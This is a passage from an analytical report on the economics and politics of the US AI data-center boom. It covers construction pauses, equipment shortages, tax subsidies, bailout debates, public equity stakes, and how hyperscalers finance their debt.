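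Much larger numbers have appeared in the news, mostly because they measure how much capacity a pause could affect instead of how much delay to expect. After the election, Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counted all planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group BloombergNEF. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* puts the whole US pipeline at 253 GW, so Texas's 20% share is about 50 GW.

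| Source | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in states whose next governor backs a pause | 159 GW |
| Walton | Planned capacity at risk of delay from the August pause in Texas | About 50 GW |
| Barkin and colleagues | Capacity due in 2028, if a supporter of a pause won in every state where one was running | About 30 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed if pauses last another year | Over 10 GW |
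| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed by a Texas pause until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| Tom's Hardware | Capacity delayed by local moratoriums and New York's pause | 2.3 GW |

Rystad's figures still deserve some caution because the firm assumes that companies eventually build every delayed project. It also gives speculative projects little or no weight, so losing them hardly changes the forecast. SemiAnalysis expects a larger boom overall, with about 100 GW in 2027 and 2028 together, while Rystad's numbers imply roughly 72 GW of the capacity planned for those years. That gap is about nine times the capacity delayed in Rystad's main case.

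SemiAnalysis itself has become more concerned about 2028. Barkin and colleagues say construction hasn't started on most of the 62 GW they expect that year, and they call a long Texas permit freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) goes further, predicting a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. It says 276 GW in planning is at greatest risk but doesn't estimate how much will fail.

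Even Rystad's longer pause would only modestly reduce AI's share of the economy. It would leave 7 GW less capacity at the end of 2029, which at $41 billion per gigawatt is about $290 billion of unfinished campuses. Spread over three years, that is roughly 0.3 percent of GDP a year, and companies would spend most of it later.

### Shortages hold back more than opponents do

Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Based on Rystad's totals, that is more than 20 GW, several times the capacity the pauses would delay.

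Some of the equipment data centers need is very hard to get. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the bushings for one component of large transformers take three to five years to arrive, and that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years. Gas turbines are scarce, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. The United States adds only about 15 GW a year of generating capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak times, and SemiAnalysis expects the spare capacity to run out by 2027. EC&M reports that contractors name power and labor supply as their main obstacles.

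Estimates of how many projects these shortages delay have the same problem as estimates of opposition. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due in 2026 to be late or canceled, mainly for lack of power and electrical equipment (Sims, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, which are the most likely to be delayed, and misses many buildings already under construction. Sightline's list included only nine cancellations in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

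A data center needs a site, power, equipment and chips, and the scarcest of these limits how much gets built. If the industry has approved sites for 60 GW but enough chips for only 45 GW, opponents can block 15 GW of sites without reducing the total built. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. When a project fails, the next buyer also takes its place in the queue for transformers and may finish sooner as a result.

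But opposition can make a shortage worse. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, planned to generate its own power from gas. In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let a gas pipeline for the campus cross state land. Three days later, after about 7,155 public comments, the state's environment department postponed its decision on the two proposed gas plants and ordered a hearing. In April Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which emit much less pollution but still need gas. The pipeline company later said there was no workable alternative route. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027. According to The Week's *Data centers* (2026), Oracle has since sent a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability for events outside its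 control.

### Do refused projects simply move?

SemiAnalysis says that a town's opposition rarely stops a serious project. Developers often withdraw before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a rejection. They then submit a different design, look for a more receptive county, or choose land outside city limits, where fewer bodies have to approve the project. They can do this because, by Nieboer's estimate, they already hold land for about 272 GW of capacity.

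This account is plausible, but it comes from analysts who work closely with the industry. No published study seems to have tracked how many refused projects reopened elsewhere. SemiAnalysis's national forecast barely changed in the year to September 2026, which is equally consistent with projects moving and with the firm's other explanation, that opponents mostly defeated projects nobody was going to build.

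The day after midterm elections that favored opponents of data centers, shares in Vertiv and Modine, which make cooling equipment for the centers, fell by 12.9 and 21.4 percent, according to The Daily Upside. Amazon and Microsoft rose by more than 6 percent. If investors had thought every refused project would be built elsewhere, the equipment makers' shares should have fallen little. Investors apparently expected somewhat less construction or later orders, though that day's prices also reflected everything else about the election.

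Whether a developer can practically move a project probably depends on how far along it is when it meets resistance. Nieboer estimates that a developer spends less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, so a company can abandon a site cheaply at that stage. Once the chips have arrived, each idle year costs $8.4 to 14.7 million per megawatt, or $1.7 to 2.9 billion for 200 megawatts of computing equipment. A company will therefore fight hard, or pay a great deal, to keep a site that is nearly finished.

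Developers can still build in states with no statewide pause and no change of regulator. These states, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, account for about half of the capacity that Rystad expects but companies haven't started building. Building there may become more expensive, however. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 200-megawatt campus, that is up to $300 million, or about 4 percent of its cost, which a hyperscaler can manage more easily than a speculative developer. Jefferies, an investment bank, likewise expects Hinojosa's victory to raise costs in Texas more than it reduces construction.

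Only a national pause would stop companies from moving between states. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, on March 25, 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). By More Perfect Union's count, fewer than a tenth of the members of the next Congress campaigned on a federal moratorium. President Trump would almost certainly veto one. He has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko).

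## Will US governments subsidise, rescue or part-own the industry?

US governments already pay part of the cost of the AI buildout, mostly through tax breaks that legislatures don't vote on each year. These subsidies are small compared with what companies spend. Rescuing the industry after a crash could cost far more, and politicians in both parties have promised not to do it. Giving the public shares in AI companies is much more popular, but it could make that promise harder to keep.

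### What public support adds up to

One large federal tax break lets companies deduct the full price of computing equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. Congress made this rule permanent in 2025. Under the ordinary schedule, a company deducts 20 percent of the price in the first year and the rest over the next five. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company gains only by paying its tax later. For each dollar of equipment, the gain is

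τ × (1 − Σ d(k) ÷ (1 + r)^k),

where τ is the tax rate, d(k) is the fraction that the company would ordinarily deduct k years after the purchase, and r is its interest rate. With the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent, this comes to 1.7 cents.

The owner of the 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's analysis, which contains $5.6 billion of computing equipment, would pay about $940 million less tax in the first year and the same amount more over the following five. The delay is worth about $96 million, or 1.2 percent of the cost of the campus. But the Treasury is in effect lending the owner $940 million interest-free, which matters a lot to a company that would otherwise have to borrow. Only a company with enough taxable profit can use the whole deduction at once, so the rule helps Microsoft more than it helps a loss-making AI lab.

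States help mainly by exempting data center equipment from sales tax. A 6 percent sales tax on the same campus's equipment would cost $336 million, so a state exemption can be worth more than three times the federal write-off. Virginia's exemption cost the state about $930 million in its 2023 budget year, before most of the boom.

Other support is smaller or harder to value. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centers. The subsidy is only the interest that the borrower saves, perhaps $20 to $30 million a year. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, but a purchase is a subsidy only if the government overpays. The Energy Department has offered companies federal land for data centers and runs the Genesis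 Mission, a program that applies AI to scientific research. It is hard to say how much of either counts as support for the industry.

The two main tax breaks are easier to estimate for the whole country. Companies will buy about $400 billion of computing equipment in 2026 if Goldman Sachs' August estimate of American AI investment is right and computing equipment makes up the same share of that investment as it does of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

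| Support | Rough value in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off | $7 billion | 1.7% of $400 billion |
| State sales-tax exemptions | Up to $24 billion | 6% of $400 billion, if every state exempted all of it |
| Defense contracts with four developers | Under $1 billion | Maximum value of the contracts |
| Three Mile Island loan | Under $0.1 billion | Interest saved |

The total is about $30 billion, or 5 percent of the $581 billion that Goldman expects companies to invest in AI in the United States this year. The sales-tax figure is too high, because some states do tax the equipment, but the total leaves out the CHIPS Act's grants to chip plants and local property-tax cuts such as the one in Clarksville. The estimate is good enough to show that investors, lenders and customers provide nearly all the money.

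The tariff exemption for computing equipment may be worth more than everything in the table. If companies kept importing this equipment at the pace of November 2025, about $42 billion a month, a 10 percent tariff would raise $50 billion a year. The exemption is a subsidy if these companies are compared with other importers, but most governments wouldn't consider it one.

AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the government has already started bailing out the industry. It defines a bailout as something that prevents a collapse, but most of the tax breaks go to very profitable companies that are in no danger of collapsing. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says the public has already paid more than its fair share, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. That may be true, but judging by the amounts, repealing every tax break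 in the table would raise the cost of AI investment by only a few percent, and most companies would keep building.

The state exemptions look the most vulnerable after the midterms. Gina Hinojosa, for example, campaigned on ending the one in Texas. A state that is alone in repealing its exemption may lose projects to its neighbors. This is a strong reason to keep it, but a weaker one if several large states repeal theirs at about the same time.

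### How a loan guarantee moves the risk

A loan guarantee is a backstop for one particular debt. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year. Lenders could earn interest at a rate r from safe government bonds instead, so they ask the developer for a rate i that makes up for their expected losses:

(1 + i) × (1 − d × L) = 1 + r.

Here d is the chance that the developer defaults and L is the fraction of the debt that lenders then lose. If r is 4 percent, d is 5 percent and L is 60 percent, lenders will ask for 7.2 percent. With a full guarantee they can't lose anything, so they will accept 4 percent, and the developer saves about $320 million in interest.

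Taxpayers take over the loss that lenders no longer fear. They have a 5 percent chance of paying $6.2 billion, which is an average cost of about $310 million. The government could charge the developer a fee of that size, but then the developer would gain almost nothing. (In practice lenders also charge extra because data centers might all fail together, and a guarantee moves that danger to taxpayers as well.)

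Guarantees are politically attractive because they look cheap. The federal budget records the expected loss on a guarantee, not the amount of the loan, so this guarantee would appear as roughly $300 million. Guaranteeing $500 billion of such loans would appear as about $15 billion, but if half the borrowers failed in a crash, taxpayers would owe about $150 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

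In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in data centers. Many people took this as a request for taxpayer guarantees. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions. Friar also denied asking for a bailout.

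Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) reports that on October 27, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip plants to AI servers and data centers. It had also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of transformers and other grid equipment. These measures would make data centers cheaper or quicker to build without guaranteeing OpenAI's own debts.

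The tax credit would probably have been worth much more than a guarantee. It covers 35 percent of the qualifying cost of a chip plant. If the entire cost of a data center qualified, the $8.2 billion campus would receive about $2.9 billion, and the credit on all American AI investment in 2026 would be about $200 billion. That $200 billion would be more than six times the support in the table and about 0.6 percent of GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Apollo program at its peak. Congress might have limited the credit to part of the cost. The public argument was about the word "backstop", and the tax credit attracted much less attention.

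### Promises not to rescue AI companies

On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats introduced a House resolution opposing any future bailout of AI companies. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the resolution's main demands are that insolvent AI companies go through ordinary bankruptcy, executives who broke the law give back their gains, and federal help go to workers, retirees and poor communities.

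The draft by Casar (2026) lists the methods it opposes, including emergency Federal Reserve lending, direct government investment and debt guarantees. It also covers banks and other financial firms that fail because they lent to the AI industry. This matters because in 2008 the government spent most of its rescue money on lenders rather than builders of unsold houses.

Introducing his November opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, Senator Adam Schiff said that no AI company is too big to fail and that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout (Schiff, 2026). He plans to propose his own resolution against AI bailouts, and would be the first senator to do so, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Regulators have also begun to warn about the industry's debts.

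Some conservatives agree with the Democrats. The Townhall opinion piece *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urges Republicans to support the House resolution, arguing that investors examine a company more carefully when they expect to bear its losses.

That argument fits the lending formula. If lenders think there is a chance p that the government would cover their losses, they expect to lose (1 − p) × d × L. In the example above, a 50 percent chance of a rescue lowers the interest rate from 7.2 to 5.6 percent. The developer saves more than $160 million a year, although the government has promised nothing and no cost appears in the budget. A convincing promise never to rescue AI companies would remove that subsidy and make AI investment slightly more expensive.

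The resolutions may not convince lenders, because neither would be binding. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) notes that the House resolution only states the chamber's position. It will also expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution's chances have improved since the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majority at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) points out that Waters is likely to lead the House committee that oversees banks.

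Since 2010, federal law has barred the Federal Reserve from making an emergency loan to save a single failing company. The Fed can still create a program open to many borrowers, as it did in 2020 when it bought the bonds of large corporations. Such a program could help AI companies without naming them. Congress would have to change the law to prevent this, and a later Congress could reverse the change.

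Promises not to rescue an industry are hard to keep in a crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Many members who changed their votes still disliked the banks but had become more afraid of what would happen without a rescue.

Casar's resolution would also leave room for disagreement, because it says bankruptcies should put the holders of pension and retirement funds first. Those funds own shares and bonds in AI companies, so protecting their members from losses could mean compensating investors in the industry. Congress will probably not give money directly to an AI lab while voters feel as they do now. A rescue of the lenders, or of the bond market as a whole, seems more plausible.

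### Is the new permitting law a hidden bailout?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, often called BAAJA, speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it in November 2026 by 62 votes to 33, and the House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records that President Trump signed it on December 3.

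Under the law, federal agencies will usually have 120 days after an environmental review to approve or reject a project, and opponents will have 150 days to file certain lawsuits, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. The law also makes it harder for a later administration to revoke a permit. Power lines, solar farms, wind farms and pipelines benefit, and the Los Angeles Times' *House approves largest overhaul of permitting rules since clean energy era began* (2026) counts AI data centers among the projects that should move faster.

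Before the House vote, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer called the bill a covert bailout in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. They took the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who studied rescues after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. In a covert bailout, the government helps struggling companies by loosening rules, cutting taxes or protecting them from competitors, so the cost is harder to see than in an overt bailout, which provides cash or guarantees. They see BAAJA as part of a pattern. In the summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled it would exempt some data center debt from important requirements, and in November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks.

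Lau and colleagues also cite the president's behavior toward Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. By their account, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, Trump lobbied the board directly, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. This cost taxpayers nothing, but it suggests that the administration would try to stop a fall in AI stocks.

The permitting law is hard to call a bailout, since most companies that build data centers are not struggling, many of the law's beneficiaries have nothing to do with AI, and its drafters had negotiated over permits for years. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer make a stronger argument about who will pay if a data center fails. The law's supporters say data centers must pay for the new power plants and lines they need, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say developers don't have to pay in advance. A utility only has to obtain "reasonable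 financial assurances" that it can recover the cost from the data center's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few other assets.

Suppose a utility spends $400 million on power supply for a 200-megawatt campus and plans to recover the money in equal parts over 20 years. If the owner goes bankrupt after five years, $300 million remains unpaid (ignoring interest). Without collateral, other ratepayers may have to cover it unless a new owner takes over the site. Virginia's new collateral rules, which can require up to $300 million for a campus of this size, would protect them. "Reasonable" assurances could mean a similar amount or much less. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also has to rewrite its policies on how data centers pay for transmission, so the law's effect on ratepayers will depend partly on rules it hasn't written yet.

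Defenders of BAAJA mostly talk about energy. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write it, expects lower electricity costs, more than 100,000 jobs and very large cuts in emissions, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Representative Ritchie Torres argues that natural gas has received faster permits since 2005 and that renewable energy needs the same treatment. The leaders of the New Democrats, a moderate group in the House, said the law puts the toughest restrictions yet on data centers (Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026)).

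House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against the permitting reform bill, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits, but many opponents cared at least as much about clean water, endangered species and the rights of Native American tribes. Some wanted to wait until January, when a Democratic majority could negotiate a better deal, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many legislators want to help the AI industry.

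BAAJA does show that Congress could pass a law that helps data centers within a month of an election in which voters rejected them almost everywhere. The law combined that help with support for clean energy and union jobs, and with a promise that data centers would cover their own costs. Mother Jones notes that the major AI companies avoided public statements about the bill. A bill that only sped up data centers would have been much harder to pass. BAAJA may also do less for data centers than its critics fear, because the local votes and state pauses of 2026 relied on zoning and state permits, while most of the law concerns federal approvals.

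### Shares for the public

The federal government already owns part of the chip industry. In August 2025 it took a 10 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that Intel was due to receive from earlier federal awards. It has since taken stakes in IBM and several quantum computing and minerals companies. Trump said in May 2026 that he should have asked for a larger share of Intel, and he has called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

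Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI in early 2025, months before the backstop dispute. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would own AI-related assets and pay the returns to citizens. By July it was discussing giving the government a stake of up to 5 percent in OpenAI, and the arrangement might include similar stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would put in no cash. It adds that the two sides had not agreed on terms. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) links the offer to growing political pressure on the industry.

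A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half of each leading AI company through a one-time tax paid in stock. The government would also get voting shares and board seats, with enough power to block decisions.

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $330 per American household. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, each household would get about $13 a year. A typical household in the PJM region may be paying that much every month in capacity charges attributed to data centers. The half of OpenAI that Sanders proposes would pay each household about $130 a year. Casar's resolution values the ten or fewer giant companies tied to AI at more than $27 trillion, and a 5 percent stake in all of them would pay each household about $400 a year at the same payout rate. But most of that value belongs to companies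 such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which have not offered a stake.

The public likes the idea of taking shares in AI companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A randomly chosen half read that Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had.

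| Version | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| Bernie Sanders | 24% | 40% | 64% |

The 5-point gap is about as large as chance alone could produce, so Sanders's name may not have mattered. Young adults may be wary of AI, but they were the most in favor of owning part of it. Among people who saw the version without his name, 81 percent of those under 30 were in favor, compared with 62 percent of those 65 and over.

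Support is probably softer than 69 percent suggests. Verasight gave respondents no "don't know" option, and most supporters chose "somewhat". The question also described a gift, without mentioning that share prices can fall or that investors might put less money into AI afterwards. When Verasight included a dividend funded by taxing the industry in a list of policies that same month, only about 40 percent picked it.

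Among the same respondents, 27 percent said AI companies do more good than harm, while 37 percent said they do more harm than good. Many supporters of the stock transfer therefore seem to want to take something from the industry, and their support is not much evidence of whether they would want it to grow.

### Would a public stake make people accept more spending?

A yearly payment might help overcome the public's doubts about AI's benefits, because people would find a check more convincing than a forecast of productivity growth. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians there have found it very hard to cut.

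But $13 a year is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a local data center, since the median non-supporter in the University of Virginia survey wanted $10,000. A national dividend would also go to everyone, while the noise and construction affect a few towns. If the aim is to get data centers built, paying the same total to the neighbors would probably win more support.

Conservative critics fear that a public stake would make a bailout more likely. TheBlaze (2026) argues that officials could defend every later subsidy or guarantee as protecting the public's investment. Townhall doubts that the government would let a company it partly owned fail, and cites the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler as a warning. The carmakers are a weak example, because the government only took shares in them as part of the rescue.

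Still, owning a stake would make a rescue easier to justify. Suppose OpenAI were about to collapse, and the government could restore its old value with a $30 billion loan that might never be repaid. A government with no stake would be risking that money to save other people's shares, but if it owned 5 percent, officials could say the loan would save a public asset worth $42.6 billion. Voters who had received dividends would have a reason to agree. Even if OpenAI had donated the shares, so that taxpayers lost no cash when the price fell, they could still feel the loss.

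A government with shares in AI companies would also have a conflict of interest when it regulated them. A strict safety rule or a tax on data centers would lower the value of its shares. Officials might therefore regulate the companies more leniently, which would raise the political limit on AI spending without voters having chosen to raise it.

A stake as large as Sanders's could lower the limit instead. Investors who expected to give up half of a company would want twice the payoff before they put money in. Sanders describes a one-time stock transfer, which in theory wouldn't affect the return on new investment, but investors would have good reason to worry about a second one. The public's representatives on the boards could also vote against new data centers, either because their voters oppose them or to leave more money for dividends.

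## How much can companies finance without public help?

Private money pays for about 95 percent of American AI investment, so the boom can continue without a bailout as long as investors keep funding it. Companies usually first spend cash from their own businesses, then turn to bonds, leases, private loans and new shares. As they move down that list, the possible losses spread to people who never chose to invest in AI, such as retirement savers and holders of life insurance, and regulators who protect those people start to take an interest.

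### Cash and bonds

Operating cash flow is what a company has left from its sales after paying its running costs and taxes. The amount it must raise from outside is

capex + dividends and share buybacks + debt repayments − operating cash flow.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, according to an analyst's estimate in Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026). That is about $600 billion more cash than their businesses generate, so their own cash would cover two-thirds of the spending. The $1.8 trillion looks low, though, because the companies' guidance for 2026 plus a trillion dollars in 2027 would nearly reach that total before 2028.

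Bank of America expects hyperscalers to have capex of $1,163 billion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, according to the Italian news site LaC News24. That implies operating cash flow of roughly $1 trillion, which would cover 86 percent of the capex. Goldman Sachs expects about $400 billion of new debt that year, the same article reports. This is more than the shortfall, probably because the companies also have to repay old bonds and pay shareholders.

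When a company spends its own cash, its shareholders take the risk. They include most Americans with a retirement account, because index funds hold a lot of these companies. When a company issues bonds, insurers and more cautious pension funds also take on risk. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Federal Reserve, which also includes other companies building computing infrastructure, counted $680 billion of new debt by October. That was five times the total for 2023 and about 31 percent of what nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings borrowed in the bond market (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

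Bondholders are much safer than shareholders, since Microsoft could lose half its market value and still repay its bonds on time. But bondholders now demand higher interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long bonds, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish article on the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB thinks this may mean investors find the ratings too generous. Many of the bonds will also come due after the chips they paid for are no longer in use.

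### Leases and other promises

A company can also rent a data center from a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows to build it and repays its lenders from the promised rent. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana works this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the joint venture, so the full debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when it can start using the building, so a lease on an unfinished data center appears only in the notes to its accounts.

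The ECB found that such commitments at eight companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic) totaled more than $4 trillion in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports a slightly higher total, up 287 percent from 2025.

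The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in commitments for the same companies, excluding Anthropic. Over $1 trillion of that is leases that haven't started. The rest is take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the service, and residual value guarantees, under which a tenant compensates the owner if the building is worth less than agreed when the lease ends. The seven companies' ordinary debt is much smaller and should pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

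It would be a mistake to add the $4 trillion to the debt. The companies will pay it over many years, and a dollar due in 2040 is a lighter burden than a dollar due now. If the payments came in equal amounts over 15 years, then at 5 percent interest they would be worth

(4 ÷ 15) × (1 − 1.05^(−15)) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $2.8 trillion

today. Some guarantees will never cost anything. The total may also count the same data center twice, once when a cloud company leases it and again when Anthropic promises to rent computing time there.

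Anthropic's November 2 filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. Some of them run until 2045. If the total were spread evenly through that year, it would come to about $47 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's current annual revenue, but the early years probably cost more than that.

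If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects these debts to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. Investors and lenders would lose too. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt, and the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities.

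### Private credit and new shares

Private credit means loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. It suits data centers because a fund can negotiate special terms for a project that might open late or depend on one tenant. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimate that private loans to AI-related companies have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. They thought the total could reach $300 to 600 billion by 2030.

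They also found that these lenders charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. Share prices, by contrast, imply extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much. But lenders and shareholders could also both be right. A lender gets the same interest however well AI does, so it could consider an AI company about as likely to default as any other borrower and still agree with shareholders that the company could become enormously valuable.

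Private credit funds get much of their money from pension funds and insurers. In May the ECB simulated a severe global shock to private credit. Direct losses in the euro area were limited in the simulation, but insurers and pension funds could lose more as the prices of other loans, bonds and shares fell, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

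Selling shares creates no debt, but it shrinks existing shareholders' stake in the company. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought share sales might be too slow and expensive for funding data centers, but companies have sold a great many shares since. ECB staff expect new listings in the United States to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. Anthropic's offering on November 19 raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That would pay for two one-gigawatt campuses, or cover 9 percent of Anthropic's commitments.

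The ECB warned that large listings can pass unmeasured risks to less informed buyers, including small savers. Savers in an index fund can end up owning the shares without choosing them, because the fund buys them when the company joins the index.

| Source of money | Who could lose | Regulators with a reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Shareholders, including index funds | Securities regulators |
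| Bonds | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | Securities and insurance regulators |
| Leases and separate entities | Developers' lenders, including banks | Bank regulators and accounting rule-makers |
| Private credit | Insurers and pension funds | Insurance and pension regulators |
| New shares | Small savers and index funds | Securities regulators |

### Central banks warn, and a regulator loosens

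Central banks grew more worried during 2026. In January the BIS economists called the risks moderate. By their measure, the AI boom was then about 1 percent of US GDP, no bigger than the US shale oil boom of the 2010s, and earlier booms in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining had been more than five times as large. Even so, GDP growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average when earlier booms ended.

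By November the Federal Reserve's financial stability report had a separate section on data center debt for the first time. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said share prices depended on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that deals in which AI companies finance their own customers made it hard to judge real demand. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others.

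None of them predicted a crash. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, was less concerned about direct losses because debt still financed only a limited part of the boom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He worried more about hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares and might all have to sell at once.

So far the warnings have led to closer supervision but not to limits on lending. On the day it published its warning, the Bank of England set out plans to reduce British lenders' capital requirements. The reduction would free about £100 billion of lending capacity, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

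In the United States, the main decision on data center debt made borrowing easier. It concerns securitization, in which an entity sells bonds and repays them from a particular pool of assets. Before 2008, lenders bundled bad mortgages into bonds and sold all the risk to others. Congress responded by requiring the sponsors of asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk, normally 5 percent. Related rules forbid certain conflicts of interest, such as betting against one's own bonds, and require reports on outside checks of the assets.

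On July 29, 2026, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff agreed with the law firm Latham & Watkins that these rules don't apply to a common type of data center bond. Mondaq's *SEC Moves Quickly To Confirm A Familiar Exchange Act ABS Test* explains the reasoning. The rules cover "self-liquidating" assets, which turn into cash by their own terms within a fixed time, as a car loan does as the borrower repays it. A data center still exists after the bonds are repaid, and its owner has to find customers and buy electricity to earn anything from it.

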